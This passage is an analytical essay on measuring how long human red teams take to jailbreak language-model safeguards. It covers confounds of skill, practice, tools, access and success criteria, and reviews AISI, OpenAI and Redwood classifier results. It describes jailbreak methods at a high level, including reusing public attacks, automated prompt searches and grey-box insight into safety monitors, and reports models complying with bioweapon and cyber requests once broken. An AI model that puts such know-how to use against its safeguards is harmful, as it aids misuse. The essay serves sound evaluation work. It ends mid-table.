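# Controlling for attacker skill, fatigue and learning when timing human red teams

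## What a time-to-break figure measures and what distorts it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In AI the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and often add separate classifiers that screen what users type and what the model answers. A red-teamer tries to get the model to answer those requests anyway. A method that works is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of the requests a model should refuse, and it worries developers more than a single lapse does because a harmful project requires answers to many questions. The target is whatever is being attacked, whether a model, a safeguard or an ordinary computer system.

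Whether red-teamers can break a target does not, on its own, distinguish good safeguards from bad ones very well. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Testers therefore measure effort as well, as security engineers have long done. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) recounts that classical security rates a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it when the attacker knows the design. For human attackers, the obvious unit of effort is time. Time-to-break is the working time an attacker or team spends before a first attack that meets a fixed success criterion.

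A longer time-to-break on a newer system sometimes means stronger protection, and developers and evaluators often read it that way. But the time also depends on who attacked, what they already knew and how hard they tried. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the institute's own testing, Davies called time-to-break a "pretty rough metric".

### What counts as a break

The success criterion determines when the clock stops, and criteria vary widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug-bounty programme in which the AI company Anthropic gave red-teamers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then scored their answers against those of a model without safeguards. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. No report contained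 answers to more than five with similar detail to that model's. An evaluator who defined a break as seven answers at half detail would therefore have counted nine breaks, but would have counted none in the same reports if the definition required similar detail.

Other testers define a break differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses eight questions and keeps the half-detail threshold. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, counted a break as one passage of fiction whose last sentence introduced an injury that a classifier had failed to flag. Minutes spent on that last task are not comparable with hours spent on a universal jailbreak.

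### Elapsed time, person-hours and attempts

If ten people attack a target for five eight-hour days, the elapsed time is a week, the person-hours (working time summed over all attackers) total 400, and the number of attempts may be in the thousands. Elapsed time falls when more people join. Person-hours correct for head count, but they treat ten people working 40 hours each as equal to one person working 400, even though only the person working 400 has time to build on what they found in the first hundred hours. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 person-hours in their programme, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They also estimate 183 active participants, or about 26 hours each, so the large total is weak evidence about what one determined expert could do in 500 hours.

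The number of hours depends on how researchers count them. Sharma and colleagues divided usage logs into fixed blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each user was active, and calibrated the result against participants' own reports, which they warn may push the estimate up. Under the later Anthropic protocol in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers report their own development time, and their queries are counted separately. Ziegler and colleagues had contractors clock in and automatically clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity, which can leave out long stretches of thinking away from the screen. Their published figure is total working time divided by the number of successes, so it measures the average time per break rather than the time to a first one.

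Counting attempts suits automated attackers. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), for example, treats red-teaming as a race to the first jailbreak within a fixed number of strategies and conversational turns. But an attempt can take almost no effort. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A person making one attempt every two minutes would need 13 hours to make that many, while a script might need a few minutes. Timm and colleagues estimate cost instead of time, at about $58 to find a universal jailbreak by random search on one model and $278 on another. Dollar figures make people and machines easier to compare, but they still depend on how skilfully the attacker searches.

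### A model of the time

The main influences fit on one line:

log time = target difficulty − attacker skill − learning + fatigue + noise

Taking the logarithm of time helps because these influences tend to multiply. Practice, for example, is more likely to cut an attacker's times by some percentage than by a fixed number of minutes on every task. On a log scale, multiplication becomes addition, so each influence gets its own term, and a difference between two log times corresponds to a ratio between the two times.

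*Target difficulty* is the log of the time that a reference attacker who is rested and new to the task would typically need to break the target. It depends on both the target and the success criterion. When experts steered the search, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. The newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains, so whether Grok became harder to break depends on the kind of request.

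*Attacker skill is* the ability a person brings to any target. The same study gives an idea of its effect by comparing expert-chosen combinations of known techniques with random ones. On Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones, so the expert success rate was about twelve times as high. Random search only approximates an unskilled attacker, so the ratio between two humans could be quite different. On the two models with the strongest safeguards, neither approach found a universal jailbreak.

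*Learning* covers practice effects, which are changes in performance caused by having done the same or a similar task before. It also covers target-specific learning, which is knowledge of one system that helps against that system and its close relatives but not against systems in general. *Fatigue* has a plus sign because tired attackers take longer.

*Noise* is everything else, including luck, which plays a large part in searching for a flaw. Suppose an attacker's break rate, the chance per hour of succeeding if they haven't already, stays constant. The times from two independent runs by that attacker against the same target will differ by a factor of two or more about two-thirds of the time. So even with everything else controlled, one time per system is very weak evidence that one system takes twice as long to break as another.

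A single time cannot separate the target's difficulty from the attackers' skill, because increasing both by the same amount leaves the predicted time unchanged. If the same people attack two targets, their skill cancels out of the comparison, which is a good reason to keep the team together. Learning and fatigue do not cancel, because they change between the first test and the second.

### Motivation, tools, access and public knowledge

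Motivation and payment rules also deserve terms of their own. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that red-teamers who work for the developer, or own shares in it, may not want to hold up a release, and that people get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Sharma and colleagues paid participants once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and they acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks if they had had more to gain.

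Tools can change the time to break a system as much as a new defence does. Contractors working for Ziegler and colleagues took an average of 20 minutes to fool an early classifier by hand and 13 with an editing tool. Against a hardened classifier, they took 44 minutes by hand and 26 with the tool. Hardening therefore multiplied the time by 2.2 when contractors worked by hand. A tester who timed the old classifier without the tool and the new one with it would have recorded 20 and 26 minutes, an increase by a factor of only 1.3.

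Access includes which parts of the system attackers can reach and what they know about its design. People who hold a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can strip out trained refusals and switch off outside filters with little effort. In the Anthropic programme, the organisers described the system's architecture to participants and told them which of their answers had passed, which is more help than an outsider would get. Account bans also slow real attackers, but they make test times erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving bans off in the main test, measuring the delay they cause in a separate test, and adding that delay to the main result.

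Public knowledge shortens time-to-break because a red teamer can find and apply an attack already posted online in minutes, and the measured time excludes the hours its inventor spent. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the longer time the institute took to break a newer model as "a roughly 40-fold improvement", though the shorter time in that ratio came from an attack that was already public.

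### Two ways to misread a change

A team breaks a system in 20 minutes, and the developer then adds a defence that doubles the time any given attacker needs. Without practice, the same team would now take 40 minutes. But practice since the first test has cut its times to 70% of what they were, so it takes 28 minutes, and the developer reports a 1.4-fold gain. In natural logs, the defence added 0.693 and practice subtracted 0.357, leaving 0.336, the log of 1.4.

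| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Team before practice | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Team after practice | 14 minutes | 28 minutes |

Either row gives the true ratio of 2. The team observed only the top left and bottom right cells, and comparing those mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of practice. If practice had cut the times by more than half, the new defence would have looked weaker than the old one despite being stronger. The table also assumes that practice helps equally on both systems, which isn't true when learning is target-specific. A team that still has a working attack on the old system could repeat it in a minute or two, but the same attack might be useless against the new one.

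The opposite error can occur even when the target has not changed. For example, three people attack in parallel, and the team's time ends with the first success. One of them breaks this kind of target at a steady rate of three times an hour, and the other two at a rate of once an hour each. Their combined rate is five breaks an hour, so the team takes 12 minutes on average. If the fastest attacker leaves, the combined rate falls to two breaks an hour and the average time rises to 30 minutes, which makes the unchanged target look two and a half times as hard. Measuring in person-hours reduces the error but does not remove it. The average effort per break rises from 36 person-minutes to 60, so the target still looks about 1.7 times as hard.

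### Two questions behind one number

People use a time-to-break figure to answer two different questions. One is how much harder the target is for an attacker of fixed skill and knowledge, and in the example it is twice as hard. The other is how long an attacker needs today, which in the example is 28 minutes if real attackers have learned as much as the team has. Learning distorts the answer to the first question but should be included in the answer to the second, because the people a safeguard has to stop have been learning too.

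The second question calls for a duration, not a ratio. Clymer and colleagues show how a duration could be used to estimate risk. A would-be attacker with an unguarded model gets through *r* harmful requests in *r*/*Q* days, where *Q* is the number of requests per day. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time it takes to evade them for those *r* requests. The attacker then needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the chance of success that the unguarded model would have given after *r*/*Q* days. The added time matters if it exceeds what attackers are willing to spend. In their scheme a serious attempt takes more than two weeks, so an extra 28 minutes would hardly deter anyone who had planned for that, even if the doubling was impressive as engineering.

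The result here depends on whose learning the test includes. A red team that has spent months on one developer's systems knows things outsiders don't, so it may break them faster than real attackers would. A team with no access to the forums where attacks circulate may take longer than real attackers would. Clymer and colleagues would give testers whatever the attackers have, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and would keep testing after release, when many more people start searching for attacks and sharing what they find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and to reassess regularly, since new jailbreaks can make safeguards that were sufficient at release insufficient later. An answer to the second question therefore applies only to the time of the test. A rise from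 20 minutes to 28 compares last year's attackers on last year's system with this year's attackers on this year's system. That comparison is meaningful, but it doesn't isolate the strength of the new defence.

### Why the rules must stay fixed

Times from different rounds can't be compared if the criterion for success changes between them. Chouldechova and colleagues make this argument about attack success rates, the share of attack goals that testers achieve, and it also applies to times. Two figures are comparable only if they use the same definition of success, the same range of goals and the same conditions, such as resources and information. The researchers liken ignoring these differences to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

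Using the same written criterion for both systems is not quite enough, because the people or automated judges applying it make mistakes. In one of their examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system it mostly errs by missing successful attacks, and on the other by counting failed attacks as successes, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. In a timed test, false positives stop the clock too early, and they do so more often on one system than on the other. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a fault in how the team had deployed the system. Evaluators have to decide beforehand whether such cases count, and apply the same rule to both systems.

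Stopping rules also distort the figure, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose attackers break a target at a constant rate of once every five hours, and only the successful attacks are averaged. If everyone gives up after one hour, the successes average 29 minutes. If everyone gives up after ten hours, they average about 3.4 hours. The target looks about seven times as hard under the second rule, although only the time limit changed. The attackers who gave up leave censored times, known only to exceed some value, and an average that drops them cannot be trusted under either rule.

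## Times reported by expert teams on successive AI models

The 40-fold improvement mentioned earlier comes from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts attacked two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse and over 7 hours for the second. The same team has since attacked newer models, and OpenAI has published some of the results. All of these figures are case reports of particular experts attacking a particular system, with no control group and usually few details about the conditions.

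### Ten minutes and seven hours

The attack on the first model was public, and Davies, who leads the red team, said that the team already knew it. On the second model, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak, so the 7 hours includes discovery time, while the first model's time does not. If discovering the first attack took one hour, including that hour would reduce the ratio from 42 to about 6, and if it took seven hours, the times for the two models would be about equal.

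The comparison still has some value. Public attacks presumably failed on the second model, since the expert needed a new one. So the second model, unlike the first, stopped attackers who only copy, at least for a while. But seven hours is not a good estimate of how long such an attacker would take. They can't succeed until somebody publishes a working attack, and then they need perhaps 10 minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it.

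The ratio is also uncertain because of chance. If each time came from a single run at a constant break rate, the observed ratio of 42 gives a 90% interval for the true ratio of about 2 to 800. The real interval may be narrower, because the time needed to apply a known attack varies less than the time needed to find a new one. The two times are decent evidence that the second model was harder to break under those conditions, but weak evidence that it was 40 times harder rather than 5 or 200 times.

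Davies also said that after two years of this work, the team had answered every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks. If the team was better by the second test, seven hours understates how hard the second model was to break. Any such improvement shrinks the ratio between the two times, while the public attack inflates it, and the size of each effect is unknown. Attacking an anchor target, a system left unchanged between rounds, would have helped account for the team's improvement.

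The success criterion seems to have stayed the same. According to the institute's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, both attacks performed similarly, getting the models to comply at a high rate with requests they had been trained to refuse. The institute warns that compliance does not show whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice. It names neither model and does not say whether one developer made both, so they may not be old and new versions of the same system.

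### Providers, categories and access

The institute also compared recent systems with each other, which should remove much of the effect of the team's learning. Davies said one model took about 5 hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Davies also said that, across providers, some of the latest models took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours.

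The gap between categories within a single model is a factor of 30, nearly as large as the headline gap between two models. An evaluator who timed general harmful requests one year and biological requests the next could report a 30-fold gain without any change to the model. Davies attributes such gaps to targeted investment by developers. The UK AI Security Institute explains more specifically that some monitoring components cover only one category of request, leaving the others much less protected. Coverage can also be uneven within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

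Access also makes a large difference. The institute broke models with public weights about as quickly as it broke closed models from less careful providers, or closed models on poorly defended categories.

The institute used a stricter criterion for these comparisons than for the 40-fold one. The jailbreak had to produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, whereas in the 40-fold comparison the model only had to comply. A jailbreak that took 5 hours under the stricter criterion therefore cannot be ranked against one that took 7 hours under the looser criterion, although both concern biology.

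### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

More recent figures come from tests of safeguards against misuse for hacking. In its system card for GPT-5.5, a published report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier one. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), apparently describing the same test, gives only the figure of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot.

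OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI then improved the system. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, "often developed within hours". Some kept working through long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, apparently without reducing the model's abilities. The institute's experts had grey-box access, which outside attackers lack. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

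Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, with many of the same privileges. OpenAI says its long-standing testers are "not starting from scratch" with each model, because many build up knowledge and techniques over time. This experience is useful for finding flaws, but it also means that the attackers in successive rounds are not equivalent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Failures to refuse fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. These rates can't be converted into the hours an expert team would need, because a person who sees an attack fail tries something else, while the rates are averages over whatever attacks the test set contains. OpenAI also retested earlier jailbreaks and started a new wave of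 red-teaming with its latest internal attackers, and in a later overview it calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Retesting old jailbreaks is worthwhile because attackers reuse them, but it doesn't measure how long a new one takes to find.

### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out the conditions behind each time. A dash means that the published account of the test does not specify the detail.

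| Test | Time | Attackers | Prior exposure | Access | Automation | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, biology | 10 minutes | Apparently one expert | Team already knew the attack | – | – | High rate of compliance |
| Later of two models, biology | Over 7 hours | Apparently one expert | – | – | – | High rate of compliance |
| One model, two categories | About 5 hours (biology), 10 minutes (other) | – | – | – | – | Answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's |
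| Two providers, biology | About 30 minutes and 5 hours | – | – | – | – | Answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours | – | Earlier work on OpenAI systems | – | – | Prohibited content for every request supplied |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | Often "within hours" | – | Earlier OpenAI systems and earlier rounds | Grey-box | – | Universal jailbreak, no threshold given |

The comparison between the two categories on one model is the cleanest, because the target is the same and the attackers come from the same team. Most of that gap probably reflects uneven safeguards, but the order of the tests could also matter, because an attack developed for the harder category might take only minutes to reuse on the easier one. The comparison between providers is also fairly good, although the institute has worked closely with some developers. That collaboration could make a provider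 look weaker, because the experts have learned about its systems, or stronger, because the developer has had a chance to block the experts' favourite attacks.

The reported times of seven hours, six hours and "within hours" don't establish a trend, so we can't conclude from them that progress has stalled. The first is for biology and the other two are for hacking, where safeguards have a different history. The first model also may not have come from OpenAI.

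GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come closest to a before-and-after pair, with the same developer, the same testers and the same kind of misuse. OpenAI states that its cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, yet the institute still broke them in hours. The safeguards may have improved less against determined experts than against ordinary traffic, or the experts may have gained as much from practising on GPT-5.5 as OpenAI gained from new defences. Access could also have changed. In an earlier account of its work with the institute, OpenAI mentions prototypes of safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed and the reasoning of the safety monitors, so the experts may have had similar privileges with GPT-5.5. "Often within hours" could mean two hours or twelve, so the ratio of the GPT-5.6 time to the GPT-5.5 time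 could be anywhere between a third and two.

Different testers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announces the study by Timm and colleagues, lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two models that held when the researchers tested four under identical conditions. The institute broke the GPT-5.6 safeguards in every round, but it had privileged access and attacked pre-launch versions, and its experts may have been better or more persistent. Identical conditions make the leaderboard's ranking of the four models more trustworthy than one assembled from separate system cards, but a model that held in these tests could still be broken in others.

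### What an expert hour means when software does the searching

Human red-teamers now use programs for much of their repetitive work. The New York Times describes a session in which four of the institute's experts tried to get biological-weapon instructions from an unnamed chatbot. After it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. In February 2026, after the 40-fold comparison and before the GPT-5.5 test, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The table has no entry for whether the experts used it on GPT-5.5.

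If an expert spends two hours setting up an automated search, leaves it running for twenty and then spends an hour checking the result, the time-to-break is 3 person-hours or 23 elapsed hours. If the team had earlier spent 300 person-hours writing the search program, the first target took 303 person-hours and the next one 3, although the second may be just as strong. The public attack raises the same accounting problem, except that here the testers spent the discovery time themselves.

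Automation, like practice, can hide a real improvement in safeguards. If a new program makes ten times as many attempts per expert hour, and the new safeguards make each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, the expert's time stays the same. Something like this could have happened between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but the published information is not detailed enough to tell.

OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of one GPU running for about 80 years. It tested the best attack by measuring how many tasks the model completed on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of them under the attack and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0% under the attack in the first internal campaign and 0% after OpenAI added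 further defences. GPU hours can't be converted into expert hours at a fixed rate. The institute's experts were still finding jailbreaks within hours, perhaps because they understood the system well enough to search in better places.

An attack that takes experts only a few hours might take an outsider more time and effort. Thousands of suspicious requests from one account would invite the reviews, restrictions and bans that OpenAI applies to customers. OpenAI's earlier report describes switching off some mitigations and enforcement while the institute tested. An outsider would have to spread the requests over many accounts or send them slowly, and the testers' times don't include that extra work or delay.

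### From break times to a risk estimate

Developers could use such times to decide whether a model is safe to release. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues begins with a curve for each red-teamer, which plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. A time-to-break is only one point on this curve, and the rest matters too. After a universal jailbreak, the remaining requests take almost no time, so the curve is flat for hours and then rises steeply. If the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak, the curve flattens again until the attacker finds another. In the example, the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours during testing, whichever comes first. The successive rounds on GPT-5.6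 give a rough idea of how long expert attackers with privileged access take to find a replacement, which was often hours.

The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves to estimate how long evasion takes for any number of requests, and puts the result into a formula for annual risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of serious attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. Safeguards lower this average because evading them takes extra time, which shifts *p*(*t*) to the right. The AI system's contribution to risk is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

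An example with invented numbers shows how break time affects the formula's result. Ten people make an attempt each year, half of them willing to invest 150 hours and the other half 500. They have no chance of success without a model, and each 100 hours of work with an unguarded model adds one percentage point to a person's chance. The expected number of successes is then 0.325 a year. A safeguard that takes 7 hours to evade, and once evaded no longer restricts the model, reduces that number by about 2%, from 0.325 to 0.318. If evasion takes 280 hours instead, the people willing to invest 150 hours never get through, and the others have only 220 hours left for the project. The expected number then falls by about two-thirds, from 0.325 to 0.11.

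In this example, increasing the expert time from 10 minutes to 7 hours makes very little difference to the risk if attackers are as fast as the experts. Most of the protection depends on assuming they are much slower. If novices take 40 times as long as the institute's expert took on the second model, they need 280 hours. The result depends more on that multiplier than on whether the expert took six hours or seven, and the institute has published no measurement of the multiplier.

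Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that this is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative. Too many conservative assumptions, though, can lead to repeated false alarms, which burden developers for no benefit. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than none, which seems right as long as nobody treats the output as more precise than the break times that went into it.

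### Whether experts give a safe bound for novices

The safety case requires red-teamers to be more competent, on average, than individual novices who might misuse the model. They must also have comparable resources and good incentives, including large payments for success. If these conditions hold, the red team's times should be shorter than a novice's, and a developer who uses them will err on the side of overestimating the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. Grey-box access also tends to shorten the red team's times. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take "far longer" than its expert to develop an attack like the one on the second model. This expectation is reasonable, but it isn't a measured result.

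This applies to novices who have to invent an attack, but many won't have to. The 10-minute break used a publicly available attack, and a novice who can follow instructions might not take much longer. The institute still finds recent systems that can be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and on those systems the difference in time between experts and novices could be small.

A bound on how quickly one novice can invent an attack also doesn't account for the number of novices trying, and a large group could have an attack sooner. If an expert needs seven hours and novices are 40 times slower, each novice has a break rate of one per 280 hours. If a thousand of them try independently, the first success comes after an average of 17 minutes of effort each. Most of them may be curious and harmless, but if the successful one posts the method, people who intend harm can use it. The real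 time would be longer than 17 minutes, because real novices are less independent than this and some would never succeed.

When a developer works with the same red team repeatedly and fixes whatever it finds, the safeguards may become particularly good at resisting that team's usual methods. The team's times would then get longer, even though an outsider who thinks differently could still get in quickly. Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by barring the developer from training on the red team's attempts, except through the same patching that would happen after release.

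## Controlled comparisons of AI systems attacked by hired red-teamers

The expert reports had no control group. In a controlled comparison, the same people attack the old and new systems over the same weeks and under the same rules, without knowing which is which. Redwood Research, an AI alignment organisation, ran a test like this in 2022 on four versions of a text classifier, and it is probably still the most thorough published example.

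### Four classifiers in random order

The classifiers filtered the output of a story generator. The generator adds one sentence to a three-sentence extract, and the classifier has to reject that sentence if it introduces an injury. Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on labelled fan fiction and then three more, adding another kind of attack to the training data each time: passages that contractors had written by hand, then machine paraphrases of those passages, then passages that contractors had rewritten with an assisting tool. They trained all four on the same number of examples, 166,210, so the later classifiers had no advantage in the amount of data.

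The classifiers also had to be about equally strict with harmless text, because nobody can break a classifier that rejects everything. The researchers made each one as strict as they could without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories. All four then rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of harmless passages.

Each contractor got the four classifiers in a random order and switched classifiers every day, without knowing which one they had. The test ran for 14 days, long enough for everyone to spend at least three days on each. Passages had to score below a threshold of about 0.2%. This threshold varied slightly between classifiers, so the researchers rescaled the displayed scores to make it always appear as 5%. Earlier rounds of the project had also used 5%, so the stricter test looked familiar to contractors. The interface logged working time, with the automatic clock-out described earlier.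 Other contractors checked that each submitted passage described an injury.

In an ordinary before-and-after test, the newest version always comes last, when the attackers have had the most practice. Randomizing the order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue across all versions. Hiding the version from attackers matters because those who know they have the hardened one might give up sooner or try harder.

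### Why the researchers fixed the hours

Ziegler and colleagues had contractors attack each classifier for about the same number of hours, instead of collecting the same number of successful attacks on each. They were concerned that contractors might differ in which classifiers they were relatively good at attacking, which would bias a comparison based on a fixed number of successful attacks.

Suppose two contractors each take 20 minutes per break on an old classifier. On a new one, the first still takes 20 minutes but the second takes 80. If each works on the new classifier for eight hours, they make 24 and 6 breaks, an average of 32 minutes per break. If each has to make ten breaks, they need 1,000 minutes in total, or 50 minutes per break. The new classifier looks 1.6 times as hard with fixed hours and 2.5 times as hard with a quota, because the slower person accounts for 800 of the 1,000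 minutes. A quota would also have kept people on the hardest classifier for longest, giving them more time to learn its weaknesses and to get tired.

Contractors spent a whole day on one classifier, which gave them the chance to learn tricks specific to it, as the researchers acknowledge. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since real attackers also stay with a target and learn it, but it affects how the average time per break should be interpreted. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to find a trick that works, and then ten minutes for each further break. An eight-hour day produces 37 breaks at an average of 13 minutes each, the same average that contractors achieved on the baseline classifier with the tool. An average of 13 minutes, calculated as total time divided by breaks, is therefore compatible with a first break that took 13 minutes or two hours. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our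 robust injury classifier project*, a reassessment from later in 2022, reports that many contractors found simple tactics and used them repeatedly, so the average probably understates how long a first break took.

### A doubling, for these attackers

Each classifier took longer to break than the one before. The table compares the baseline with the final classifier and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

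| | Baseline | Final classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2.0 |
| By hand | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5) |

The figures with the tool are much more precise. Contractors submitted 1,584 tool-assisted passages across the four classifiers, and 84% of them were injurious, or about 1,330 breaks. Treating the two times as independent gives an interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.3 for the ratio with the tool. Redwood's intervals could still be too narrow if the calculation treated every break as independent, because breaks by the same contractor tend to be similar. The figures by hand come from a smaller experiment on these two classifiers only, and the researchers describe random assignment only for the main experiment.

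A researcher also rated the severity of ten breaks of each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found those of the later classifiers somewhat less blatant. The worst break of the baseline stated outright that a character had lost a hand, while the worst break of the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. The instructions encouraged this by telling contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. The grading was also lenient. After a misunderstanding with a supplier, checkers could answer only "Yes" or "No", not "Unsure", and many borderline passages counted as breaks.

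If borderline passages made up a larger share of breaks on the final classifier than on the baseline, the doubling in time per break understates the improvement against clear injuries. For example, if a quarter of the baseline's breaks and half of the final classifier's breaks were borderline, counting only clear injuries would give times of about 17 and 52 minutes per break, a ratio of 3.

The researchers, however, were better attackers than the contractors. Despite the training, one of them used the same tool to find a passage that got past the classifier even though a character unambiguously dies in it. This took about an hour according to the paper, and a nearly identical passage took around 40 minutes according to the later reassessment. Nobody reported how long the same researcher needed to break the baseline equally blatantly, so we can't say whether the training slowed down the strongest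 known attacker.

The contractors' earlier work may also have inflated the ratio. Surge AI, which supplied contractors, says its team worked out tactics against Redwood's classifier and delivered tens of thousands of examples, which Redwood used to update the classifier. Surge expected the next phase to be significantly harder because the old tactics would probably fail. If the same people took part in the timed test, they already knew tactics that still worked on the baseline but that the later classifiers had been trained against. Random order can't correct for this, because the contractors gained the knowledge before the first day. A new team would have lacked that advantage on the baseline and might have recorded a smaller ratio. Developers who keep working with one expert team face the same problem.

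Carryover within the test probably pushed the ratio in the same direction. When the researchers replayed the collected attacks, the final classifier caught most of those aimed at earlier versions, while attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions. Contractors could therefore reuse their attacks when they moved from the final classifier to the baseline, but mostly not when they moved the other way.

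Redwood Research later suspected that much of the measured increase in attack time came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks. The training made no visible difference on ordinary stories, where the four classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages. Redwood also said it regretted the overly positive tone of its first announcement. The doubling in attack time is good evidence of how the classifier would perform against similar contractors using similar attacks, but much weaker evidence for other attackers.

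### How much the tool changed the times

The assisting tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Comparing times within each column of the table shows that contractors were about 1.5 times as fast with the tool on the baseline and 1.7 times as fast on the final classifier. From the published intervals, I calculate approximate ranges of 1.2 to 1.9 and 1.1 to 2.5 for these ratios.

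Three rounds of extra classifier training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, so giving them one new tool undid well over half the gain on a log scale. The tool seems to have helped about equally on both classifiers. If so, evaluators can measure the effect of hardening with or without a tool, as long as they use the same setup for both versions. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate difference. Contractors also found the task significantly more frustrating by hand, so some of the speed-up may have come from better motivation.

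The size of the effect probably depends on what counts as a break. Redwood Research guesses that the tool would save far more time on blatant failures like the researcher's, which needed several passes of word replacement. The tool also relied on information from inside the classifier, which outside attackers usually don't have. The factor of 1.5 to 1.7 is one measurement from one task, so a tool for finding universal jailbreaks could save much more time or much less.

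### Five levels of reasoning effort

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on o1-preview, a chatbot model that works through a problem before answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more of this reasoning makes the model harder to break. They compared five versions that differed only in how much reasoning OpenAI set the model to do. The comparison therefore avoids one of Redwood's problems, because the researchers had not trained the stronger versions on attacks from the test.

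Forty red-teamers tried to get the model to violate its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The researchers concealed the reasoning level, randomised the order of the levels and rotated red-teamers between batches of work. The brief description doesn't specify whether everyone attacked all five levels. Red-teamers could still have guessed the level from the wait for an answer, which is usually longer with more reasoning, unless the interface hid the delay.

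The outcome was the average number of attempts per successful attack. The researchers collected 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried each one at the other four levels, which gave 80 transferred attacks per level.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
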